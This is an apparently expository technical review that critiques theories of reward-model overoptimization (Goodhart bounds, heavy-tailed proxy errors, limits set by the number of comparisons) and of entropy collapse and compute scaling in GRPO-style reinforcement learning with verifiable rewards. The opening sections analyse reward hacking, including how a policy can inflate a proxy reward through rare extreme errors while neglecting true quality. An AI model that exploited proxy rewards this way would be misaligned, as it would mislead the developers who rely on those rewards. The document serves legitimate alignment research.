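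Mroueh reaches a similar expression without choosing a particular curve for the gold reward. His limit on the gold gain is σ√(2K) minus a constant times a KL divergence. This would again be a term in d minus a term in d² if that divergence were K, but it is the divergence of a policy trained on the gold reward, which needn't equal K. Mroueh obtains the second term by assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the divergence. This is plausible when a policy leaves the responses on which its reward model was trained. But the fall in gold reward then follows directly from the assumption, and Mroueh doesn't derive the rate of overestimation from any property of the reward model.

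A more ambitious claim concerns the number of peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem under which best-of-n either changes the gold reward in one direction only or turns exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward. That is too general. Let u be a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its expected gold reward be 22u − 40u² + 21u³. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), which gives these values:

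| n | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 |

The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. However, if the expected gold reward has only one peak as the proxy score increases, best-of-n can't produce more than one. This would explain a single peak in the measured curve if the reward model fails only above some proxy score, but real reward models aren't guaranteed to fail this way.

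### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound fails if very large rewards are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

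Their construction raises the probability of a few extreme responses. Suppose the starting model's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. Each row of the table uses a different threshold t.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |
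| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

With a Gaussian reward of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats. Here the KL divergence approaches zero because the policy changes fewer and fewer responses, while the reward on each one grows fast enough to compensate.

If the gold reward has light tails, changing so few responses barely affects its average. The proxy reward can therefore become enormous while the policy is no better than the starting model, though not necessarily worse. A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this, but it does keep the average gold reward from falling far when the divergence is tiny.

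The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still raise the gold reward. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, since the policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme and neglecting ordinary quality. Bounding the reward rules out the problem but can introduce another when the true goal is itself heavy-tailed, as with a stock-trading agent's profits.

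Heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and the other on random text, and both sets of scores looked approximately Gaussian. They also proved that if the error has light tails and is independent of an unbounded gold reward with light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. They conclude that the error in the earlier experiments was probably not independent of the gold reward, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

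One of their examples shows how dependence can matter even when the proxy is right on average at every level of gold reward. The gold reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 receive a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. A proxy score of 6 then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a lucky error, because a gold reward of 6 is far rarer. However high the proxy score, the average gold reward therefore stays limited. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because at very high scores the responses nearest to 1 need the least luck.)

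Dependence between the error and the gold reward can also make optimization harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors occur mainly on bad responses. As the proxy threshold rises, the average gold reward falls towards its minimum, well below where it started. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. In one version, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average gold reward by a factor of 100, or by a factor of 1,000 with a lighter tail. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which responses have large errors as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

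### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The derivations so far treat the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues ask instead how much gold reward a set of M comparisons can support, whatever reward model a developer builds from it. Their answer, in simplified form, is that the gain grows like

√(min{log M, K})

With a small KL budget, K limits the gain. With a large one, the amount of data does.

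In their model, a large collection of possible responses have independent Gaussian gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons involve M pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. A policy then sees the results and the prompt and picks a suitable response. Its gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the square-root bound. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward from choosing one is just the average. The policy's expected reward therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM independent Gaussian rewards. For N such rewards, the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 log N), by the same steps that prove the square-root bound.

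To show that a policy can come close, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks them all. When a prompt arrives, the policy draws a random group of about e^K ranked responses that suit it, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the best. This costs at most K nats, for the same reason that best-of-n costs at most log n. The gain is then about

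σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))})

The logarithm grows half as fast because it contains √M rather than M, so when data are the limiting factor, the upper bound and this result differ by a factor that approaches √2 as M grows. The growth is the same with noisy comparisons, because a response's share of wins over many comparisons indicates its approximate rank.

Returns to data diminish quickly under this law. If p = 1, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the upper bound from 5.2σ to 5.6σ. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), which adds about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. A slower increase wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a faster one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to (log n) − 1, this means increasing n in proportion to M. The rule gives a rate of increase but not a starting value,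 because developers can't readily measure p.

### A plateau, not a fall

The theory of Aouad and colleagues doesn't produce a decline in gold reward, although overoptimization motivates their advice. Their proxy is the expected gold reward of each response given all the comparisons. If many responses have a proxy score of 1.2, their gold rewards average 1.2. A policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the best expected gold reward can't fall as the budget grows. It rises until the data run out and then stays level.

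The ideal proxy would give an average score to any response about which the comparisons contain no information, but a trained reward model extrapolates from the responses it was trained on and may give a high score to an unfamiliar bad one. The theory can explain why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls, because a fall requires this kind of error, which the ideal proxy doesn't make.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt, so more data also meant more prompts. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They tested the ideal KL-penalized policy by reweighting the same responses instead of training a model.

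The table gives R², the share of variation in peak gold reward that each formula explains, for selected settings. Every formula has two free constants.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
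| 4B, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the predicted form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation for every proxy size and both methods. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, it explained about 95% to 96%.

This is strong evidence that gold reward grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that it grows as √log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, √log M differs from a straight line in log M with the same endpoints by at most about 4% of the total rise. With exact labels, statistical tests favored √log M over log M for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish them for the smallest.

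In the theory, comparisons help only with responses that appear in them. The test prompts and responses in the experiments were all new, so the policy should have gained nothing if the theory applied literally. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well preferences generalize from one prompt to another, but don't derive it from the properties of a neural network. The gold rewards in the experiments also weren't Gaussian, unlike those in the theory. On the four prompts examined, the distributions leaned towards low scores.

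The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they don't test the advice to raise the KL budget with log M. The researchers also didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO need much more KL divergence than the ideal policy to achieve the same gain, so a budget that suits best-of-n could stop a reinforcement-learning run long before its gold reward peaks.

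## Derivations of the entropy and compute curves

Training with verifiable rewards involves no learned proxy, so theories of these runs start from the update rule instead of the distribution of rewards. A short derivation from that rule explains why entropy usually falls and the pass rate levels off. It doesn't produce the exponential formula for entropy, and it produces the sigmoidal law only as an approximation over a limited range.

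### Why entropy falls

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and the token's probability p is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Suppose an update changes each token's logit by an amount δ. For a small update,

change in p = p × (δ − average δ)

because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The entropy −Σ p log p then changes by −Σ (change in p) × log p. (Another term drops out because the changes in p sum to zero.) Combining the two gives

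change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, δ)

where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. Entropy falls if the update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues adapt this identity from earlier work by Jiacai Liu and combine it with the update rule. Plain policy gradient, the method that PPO and GRPO refine, changes a logit by the learning rate times p times the advantage. A variant called natural policy gradient drops the factor p. Under both methods, the sign of the advantage determines whether the logit rises or falls, so rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it.

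For example, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising the logit of the likely answer by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats, and raising the logit of the unlikely answer by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount.

The covariance is positive only when the model tends to be right where it is confident. If the correct one of two answers starts at 10% probability, training raises entropy from 0.33 nats to 0.69, where the two answers are equally likely, and then lowers it. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues measured smaller covariances on harder problems.

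### How well the covariance predicts the fall

Cui and colleagues tested the identity by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance and the drop in entropy per step both started high and settled at a lower level, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. The plotted curves show only a similar trend, although Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that the values matched exactly. A stricter test is whether the covariance and the entropy drop also move together from one step to the next.

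Jin and colleagues found only weak rank correlations between either version of the covariance and the change in entropy across five training setups for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suspect the optimizer is responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* attributes the covariance estimate's inaccuracy to a different assumption, that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. For individual tokens in three models, the correlation between the covariance estimate and the measured change in entropy was at most 0.05. An alternative formula that also uses the entropy at each position, H, reached about 0.4. In this formula, rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it otherwise. When H is 0.69 nats, the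 threshold is a probability of 50%. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a related score for single sampled tokens that separates the effect of the model's probabilities from that of the advantage.

These results cast doubt on the derivation's assumption that every token in every context has its own independently adjustable logit. In a neural network, an update for one context also changes the logits in others. The identity itself doesn't depend on this assumption, since it holds for any small change in the logits.

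The estimate is also difficult because large positive and negative covariances nearly cancel. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues found an average covariance of 0.152 among the top half of tokens but only 0.003 over all tokens, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. A small error in measuring either half could exceed the overall average.

Summed over many tokens, the estimated changes still broadly match the course of entropy. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the estimated changes for all tokens at each step. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, when entropy fell steeply from about 0.25 nats, and then approached zero as entropy leveled off.

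### Why the exponential doesn't follow

The identity describes entropy alone, whereas Cui and colleagues' formula links entropy to performance. The same algebra gives the change in average reward as Cov(reward, δ), so the reward gained per nat of entropy lost is

Cov(reward, δ) / Cov(log p, δ)

Performance follows −a exp(H) + b only if this ratio equals a exp(H) throughout training, which the derivation does not guarantee.

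A toy case with two answers, one correct, shows that it can fail. Let p be the probability of the correct answer. Fitting the exponential formula at p = 0.5 and p = 1 gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, from which the other values follow:

| True success probability | Entropy, nats | Success probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

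The covariance identity holds in this example and the exponential doesn't, so the identity can't imply the exponential.

Cui and colleagues measured a different entropy from the one in the toy model, so the toy model doesn't refute the formula for real models. They averaged entropy over all tokens in a response, and most tokens don't decide whether the answer is right. In a 500-token response, a single decisive choice between two equally likely options adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. Choices of wording can add much more without affecting the reward.

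Averaging over problems changes the shape of the curve too. Suppose that each problem switches abruptly from unresolved, with some fixed entropy and a low pass rate, to resolved, with no entropy and a high pass rate. As training resolves more problems, average performance rises linearly as average entropy falls. At the low entropies in these experiments, a straight line is hard to tell from the exponential. Real problems don't switch this abruptly, but the example shows that averaging can produce a smooth relation even if no single problem follows it.

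### A toy compute curve

The same two-answer model also gives a curve of performance against training time. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, the advantages are 1 − p and −p. Plain policy gradient raises the correct answer's logit in proportion to p(1 − p) and lowers the other by the same amount. A change in the gap between the logits changes p in proportion to p(1 − p) again. In suitable units of time,

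dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

Progress slows near certainty because the model rarely makes the mistakes it could learn from and because its probabilities respond less to a change in the logits. Once p is close to 1, the failure rate f = 1 − p follows df/dt = −f², so f falls as 1/t.

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a large group of responses. This gives

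dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^1.5

and the failure rate now falls as 4/t². *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same change as a change of objective. Training with the division effectively maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, which gives more weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

In the sigmoidal law, the gap to the ceiling eventually falls as compute to the power −B, so the toy model predicts B = 1 without the division and B = 2 with it. The fitted exponents in Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs were about 1.6 to 2.0, which seems to favor B = 2, but the exponent for the programming curve was 1.09.

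The comparison is less informative than it looks, because those fits also cover the middle of the curve. Plotting the ratio of gain made to gain remaining against time, on logarithmic axes, gives the toy's exponent at any point. When the model has made half its gain, the exponent depends heavily on where it started:

| Starting pass rate | Exponent at the midpoint, plain | Exponent at the midpoint, with division |
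|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 35% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

When the starting pass rate is 35%, the two rules have almost the same exponent at the midpoint and differ only later. This may be why Khatri and colleagues found similar curves with and without the division. It also means a fitted exponent of 1.7 isn't enough to tell which rule produced it.

### Finite groups and many problems

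The 4/t² result also requires large groups, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all pass or all fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the probability of such a silent group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of responses. With 16 responses and a pass rate of 1% or 99%, 85% of groups are silent. In recorded training data with groups of 8, 44% of all groups were silent.

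Dividing by the standard deviation eventually stops helping, because groups with no failures contribute no gradient. When failures are rarer than about one per group, the size of the average update is proportional to the failure rate f, as in plain policy gradient, instead of √f, and f falls as 1/t again. For groups of 16, the change happens at a failure rate of around 7%, so a real run might show the steeper exponent only briefly.

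The same paper tested its formulas by running GRPO on 6,000 simulated problems, each controlled by a single logit. The predicted share of silent groups matched the simulation with R² = 0.999. GRPO also made progress on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, stalled on them. These results confirm the algebra for isolated problems, but in a language model all problems share the same parameters.

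A benchmark mixes problems with very different starting pass rates. With the division and large groups, a problem that starts at 1% takes about 20 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 200. The average therefore rises more gradually than any single problem's curve. If the starting rates are spread evenly over several powers of ten, the average is close to a straight line in log compute for much of the run. The same update rule can thus produce a sigmoid-like curve on identical problems and a log-linear one on varied problems.

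The toy also predicts a ceiling of 100%, whereas the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted were between about 0.5 and 0.7.

### Other equations for GRPO

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Mroueh derives a lower ceiling from the KL penalty. If each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages, then, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

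logit(p_new) = logit(p_start) + 1 / (λ√(p_old(1 − p_old)))

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and λ is the strength of the penalty. Repeating this step can bring the success rate to a fixed point. With λ = 2, a model that starts at 20% settles at 41%, and one that starts at 40% settles at 66%. A better starting model therefore has a higher ceiling. But with λ = 0.1 the success rate in both cases exceeds 99.9%, and Khatri and colleagues' recipe has no KL penalty at all, so something else must explain their ceilings.

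*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) sorts responses into categories and derives an equation for the share q of each:

dq/dt = h × q × (category's success rate − overall success rate)

The factor h depends on the overall success rate and the group size G, and for GRPO it is at most about √(G − 1). A category grows if it succeeds more often than average, and the ratio between two categories with the same success rate stays constant. Treating all correct responses as one category gives dp/dt = h p(1 − p). Since h stays between fixed positive limits, the failure rate now falls exponentially instead of as a power of time.

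The difference arises because the toy model updates logits by plain policy gradient, while this equation changes probabilities directly, as natural policy gradient does. A large neural network follows neither rule exactly, so theory alone doesn't determine how a training run should approach its ceiling.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) models the whole reward curve as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring in thick liquid. The optimizer's settings and one measured constant determine the oscillator's mass, damping and stiffness. The derivation replaces the many interacting parts of training with their average behavior (a mean-field assumption). For three models and two group sizes, the formula fitted the training reward with R² of at least 0.91, which is modest for smooth curves.

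A damped oscillator settles exponentially, but in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, an exponential curve fitted to the first half underestimated the final pass rate by more than the sigmoid did. *Predictable GRPO* also predicts that group size doesn't affect the average course of training, and its experiments supported this. The silent-group calculation implies that group size does matter for very easy and very hard problems, so the prediction probably holds best at intermediate pass rates.

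### Strategies and answers

Cheng and colleagues derive both the sigmoidal law and the log-linear law from one model. In their model, a response consists of a strategy, chosen from a fixed library, and an answer that depends on the strategy. The response earns a reward only if the strategy is valid for the problem and the answer is correct.

To see whether training changes the choice of strategy, they compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They sampled 16 responses per question from each version on 240 questions and had a language model group the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the starting model used three methods across its responses, and the trained model used only one of them.

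The theory assumes that reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of methods the model already has. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method absent from the starting model's 16 responses, but this doesn't show that training created new methods. A method that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

The scaling theorems need stronger assumptions:

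- Training uses a single problem, very small steps of plain policy gradient and a KL penalty close to zero.
- After an initial period, the model stops getting better at carrying out valid strategies on the training problem, and only its choice of strategy changes. For that problem, all valid strategies are equally likely, as are all invalid ones.
- Training changes the choice of strategy on test problems but not how well the model carries strategies out there.
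- Training time after the initial period stands in for compute.

The probability u of choosing a valid strategy on the training problem then grows at a rate proportional to [u(1 − u)]², almost exactly as in the plain toy model. On a test problem, the logit of the corresponding probability changes c times as much as the logit of u, where c measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are.

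This model improves on the toy model by allowing a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the test score the language model would get if it always used strategies that are valid for the training problem. It could still fail because a strategy didn't suit the test problem or because it carried the strategy out badly, and better strategy choice can't fix either failure.

### One derivation, two rival laws

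The theorems cover a stretch of training in which u rises from a to b. If the stretch is short enough, some sigmoid and some straight line in log compute each match the test score with an error at most proportional to (b − a)².

This result is weak for the straight line. Over a short stretch, the distance between any smooth curve and a well-chosen line shrinks with the square of the stretch's length, so almost any smooth model of training would justify the log-linear law to the same order. The sigmoid has more constants, but the error bound in its theorem shrinks no faster as the stretch gets shorter.

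The explicit bounds are more informative than the rate at which they shrink. Cheng and colleagues say in the main text that the errors stay below 1% when u rises by up to 30 points, but in an appendix example with u between 0.65 and 0.95 and c = 1, the bounds are 4.9 points for the sigmoid and 1.75 points for the line. The test score rises by only about 5 points over that range, so the sigmoid's bound is almost as large as the gain. The actual error could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

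That stretch corresponds to only a 2.4-fold increase in compute. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues fitted their longest run over a 33-fold range and extrapolated to twice the compute. The theorems don't cover such forecasts or establish which law should hold beyond the fitted range. In Cheng and colleagues' own test, the line did better for one run and the sigmoid for the other.

A derivation that supports two rival formulas can't count as evidence for either over the other. It can explain why both fit the same data and why they disagree later, since both approximate a third curve. In the model, the time needed to reach u is proportional to g(u) − g(u₀), where u₀ is the value at the start of the strategy-only period and

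g(u) = (2u − 1) / (u(1 − u)) + 2 log(u / (1 − u))

This formula covers the whole period, not just a short stretch, but Cheng and colleagues fitted only the two approximations to their runs.

On the exact curve, 1 − u falls as 1/C late in training, so the gap to the ceiling on a test problem falls as C^−c. Performance should therefore approach its ceiling faster on problems more similar to those used in training. The fitted exponents for the mathematics run don't show this pattern. Measured against GPU-hours, B was 1.23 and 1.71 on two sets of AIME problems, 0.54 on the MATH500 benchmark and 1.69 on a planning benchmark. These exponents don't test the prediction fairly, because they come from the middle of the curve and the MATH500 fit reached the maximum allowed ceiling of 100%. Cheng and colleagues also trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, while their theory leaves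 the division out. A proper test would compare c, measured from the model's internal representations before training, with the exponents of runs continued close to their plateaus.

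## Interventions on entropy

The formula of Cui and colleagues, R = −a exp(H) + b, describes runs in which nobody tries to control entropy. By Woodward's standard, it explains performance only if it still holds when an experimenter changes entropy directly. Taken literally, it makes the awkward prediction that a policy kept at high entropy should do worse than one whose entropy collapses. With the invented constants used earlier (a = 0.5, b = 1), accuracy would be 36% if entropy were held at 0.25 nats and 50% if it fell to zero.

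Researchers usually intervene on entropy because they hope that a model that stays uncertain will keep finding better responses and end up more accurate. The formula allows this only if its constants change.

### Entropy bonuses

The traditional method is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues found this hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve performance. A KL penalty toward a reference model also stabilized entropy but made performance worse. The formula implies lower accuracy at higher entropy, but the penalty could have reduced the gains on its own by limiting how far the policy could move.

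In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus whose coefficient changed during training. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and used that value as a threshold. At each step, they raised the coefficient by a fixed amount if entropy was below the threshold and lowered it by the same amount otherwise. They applied the bonus only when entropy was below the threshold. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which leveled off early.

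The formula implies that a model that returns to its starting entropy should also return to its starting accuracy, but this model ended with higher accuracy. The result comes from one model and a benchmark of 30 problems, but it is direct evidence that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues based two more selective methods on the covariance identity, which links the fall in entropy to updates that favor already likely tokens. Both methods begin by scoring every token in a batch:

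score = (log p − average log p) × (advantage − average advantage)

Cui and colleagues scored each token by its contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, so the average score equals the covariance. For Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, the average over all tokens was close to zero, but the average over the top 0.2% was 3.1. They concluded that a few tokens with extreme scores cause most of the entropy collapse.

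Clip-Cov then takes three steps:

1. It finds the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
2. It picks some of them at random, up to 0.02% of the batch, or two tokens in every 10,000.
3. It leaves the chosen tokens out of the update.

KL-Cov instead ranks all tokens by score and selects the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It keeps the selected tokens in the update but adds a penalty on them for moving away from the policy that generated the responses. The usual KL penalty applies to every token and measures distance from the starting model.

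Both methods mostly keep unlikely tokens in wrong responses from becoming even less likely. A log probability can't exceed zero, so if the batch average is −0.3, even a token the model was certain of is only 0.3 above average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight responses is 2.65, so that token's score is at most about 0.8. A token with a probability of 1% is 4.3 below average, and in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 it scores 4.3.

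Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. One comparison method, clip-higher, only raises the upper clipping limit. The reported averages differ slightly from the means of the seven listed scores, so the table includes both.

| Method | 7B, reported | 7B, recalculated | 32B, reported | 32B, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
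| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

KL-Cov beats GRPO by an average of 2.0 points at 7B and 6.4 points at 32B, whichever way the averages are calculated. The ranking of the two new methods at 7B does depend on which averages are used. Two AIME benchmarks with 30 problems each account for 4.2 of the 6.4 points at 32B, and the results table does not include the spread across repeated runs.

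### Passing the ceiling

Entropy in the GRPO run had fallen to a plateau near zero, so according to the formula, the run had essentially reached the ceiling for its model and data. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher and still scored better. If GRPO ended at 0.02 nats and KL-Cov at 0.2, the formula with a = 0.5 would predict a score 10 points lower for KL-Cov. However, Cui and colleagues don't give a predicted ceiling for these runs, and they fitted the formula to runs on other training problems.

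Changing which tokens the model learns from evidently shifts the curve, although Cui and colleagues had concluded that the constants a and b reflect only the model and the training data. They had restricted the formula to runs without intervention, so the shift doesn't contradict their conclusion, but the formula therefore can't predict what an intervention will achieve. The ceiling b − a is the level at which one kind of training stalls, and a developer can exceed it by changing the method.

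Cui and colleagues' results also don't establish that higher entropy caused the gains, because both methods change which tokens the model learns from, and responses also became longer. They could raise entropy to different levels by clipping more tokens or strengthening the KL-Cov penalty, but they report no relationship between the level they set and performance.

### How the clipping limits move entropy

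The two clipping limits in PPO and GRPO also control entropy, though the algorithms' designers introduced them for stability. The upper limit, usually 20%, restricts increases in probability for tokens with positive advantages, and the lower limit restricts decreases for tokens with negative advantages. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

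At most positions, language models put most of the probability on one token. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top choice a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A token at 90% can't become 20% more likely, but a token at 0.1% easily can. The upper clipping limit therefore mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more common, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly stops rare tokens from disappearing, which raises it.

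To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park and colleagues replaced the rewards with coin flips. Random rewards are unrelated to a token's probability, so to a first approximation entropy should not drift without clipping. With equal upper and lower clipping limits (20% for Qwen and Llama models, 10% for an OLMo model), entropy fell in all three families. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit lowered it. Entropy stayed almost constant in a Qwen model with random initial weights. This supports the explanation, because such a model's next-token probabilities are nearly uniform, so it has no dominant tokens.

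Their most careful test addresses a doubt about the theory, which assumes simpler updates than those of the AdamW optimizer. They copied a model and its optimizer state after one update, then made the second update with neither clipping limit, one or both. On the same text, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Nothing else differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that clipping changes entropy.

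The effect on performance is less direct. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting, using real rewards, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Setting | Single-attempt accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0% ± 1.0 | 53.5% ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit (less entropy) | 35.6% ± 1.8 | 50.2% ± 4.7 |
| No upper limit (more entropy) | 38.2% ± 3.1 | 58.5% ± 2.6 |

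Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more problems when it had 32 attempts at each, but hardly changed its single-attempt accuracy. In a separate comparison of 15 pairs of limits on grade-school problems, entropy was again strongly associated with success within 32 attempts but had no clear relation to single-attempt accuracy. Cui and colleagues' formula is meant to predict average accuracy, which hardly changed even though the intervention changed entropy.

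### Other causes of entropy collapse

Jin and colleagues identified three factors that determine how fast entropy falls. The first is clipping, and their results on it agree with Park and colleagues'. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% prevented entropy collapse, while loosening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse worse. Removing both limits left entropy higher than the default limits did, which is expected if the upper limit has the stronger effect.

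With more updates per batch, entropy collapsed further under the default clipping limits but rose faster with the higher upper limit. A likely reason is that clipping has no effect on the first update, when the policy is still the one that generated the responses.

The third factor is the diversity of the training problems. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets with equally large subsets chosen by a clustering method meant to reduce variety. The less varied subsets led to lower entropy in all but one comparison. Smaller training sets also lowered entropy, but performance again hardly changed. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

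Jin and colleagues also trace entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Sampled tokens are usually ones to which the model already assigned high probability, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution further, while penalizing them shifts probability to the alternatives. This is compatible with the extreme scores of rare tokens in failed responses, because those responses also contain many ordinary tokens that push entropy up. They controlled entropy and kept performance competitive by changing the weight of positive-advantage tokens in the loss.

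Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, controlled entropy by making the clipping limits looser for rare tokens and tighter for likely ones. Adjusting the upper limit this way raises entropy, while adjusting the lower limit this way reduces it. One schedule raised entropy and then lowered it. Another let it fall, raised it and lowered it again. A third switched direction whenever entropy reached a boundary, with the lower boundary at 20% of the starting value. They report that these schedules improved benchmark results on two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. If such different schedules all help, the level of entropy at a given moment can't fully explain the improvement.

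### Spurious rewards

A spurious reward, such as a coin flip, is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so researchers can use it to change entropy without telling the model which answers are correct. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues used coin-flip rewards to test whether changes in entropy cause changes in performance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved as its entropy rose in training without clipping, and sometimes got worse as its entropy fell in training with clipping.

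An earlier explanation held that clipping itself trained the model to favor responses it already considered likely. Chen, Li and colleagues calculate that this effect can't be large. Clipping acted on at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and under their assumptions the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. They also explain why entropy can rise without clipping. In a choice between two options, small random updates raise entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability above about 82%, and lower it otherwise.

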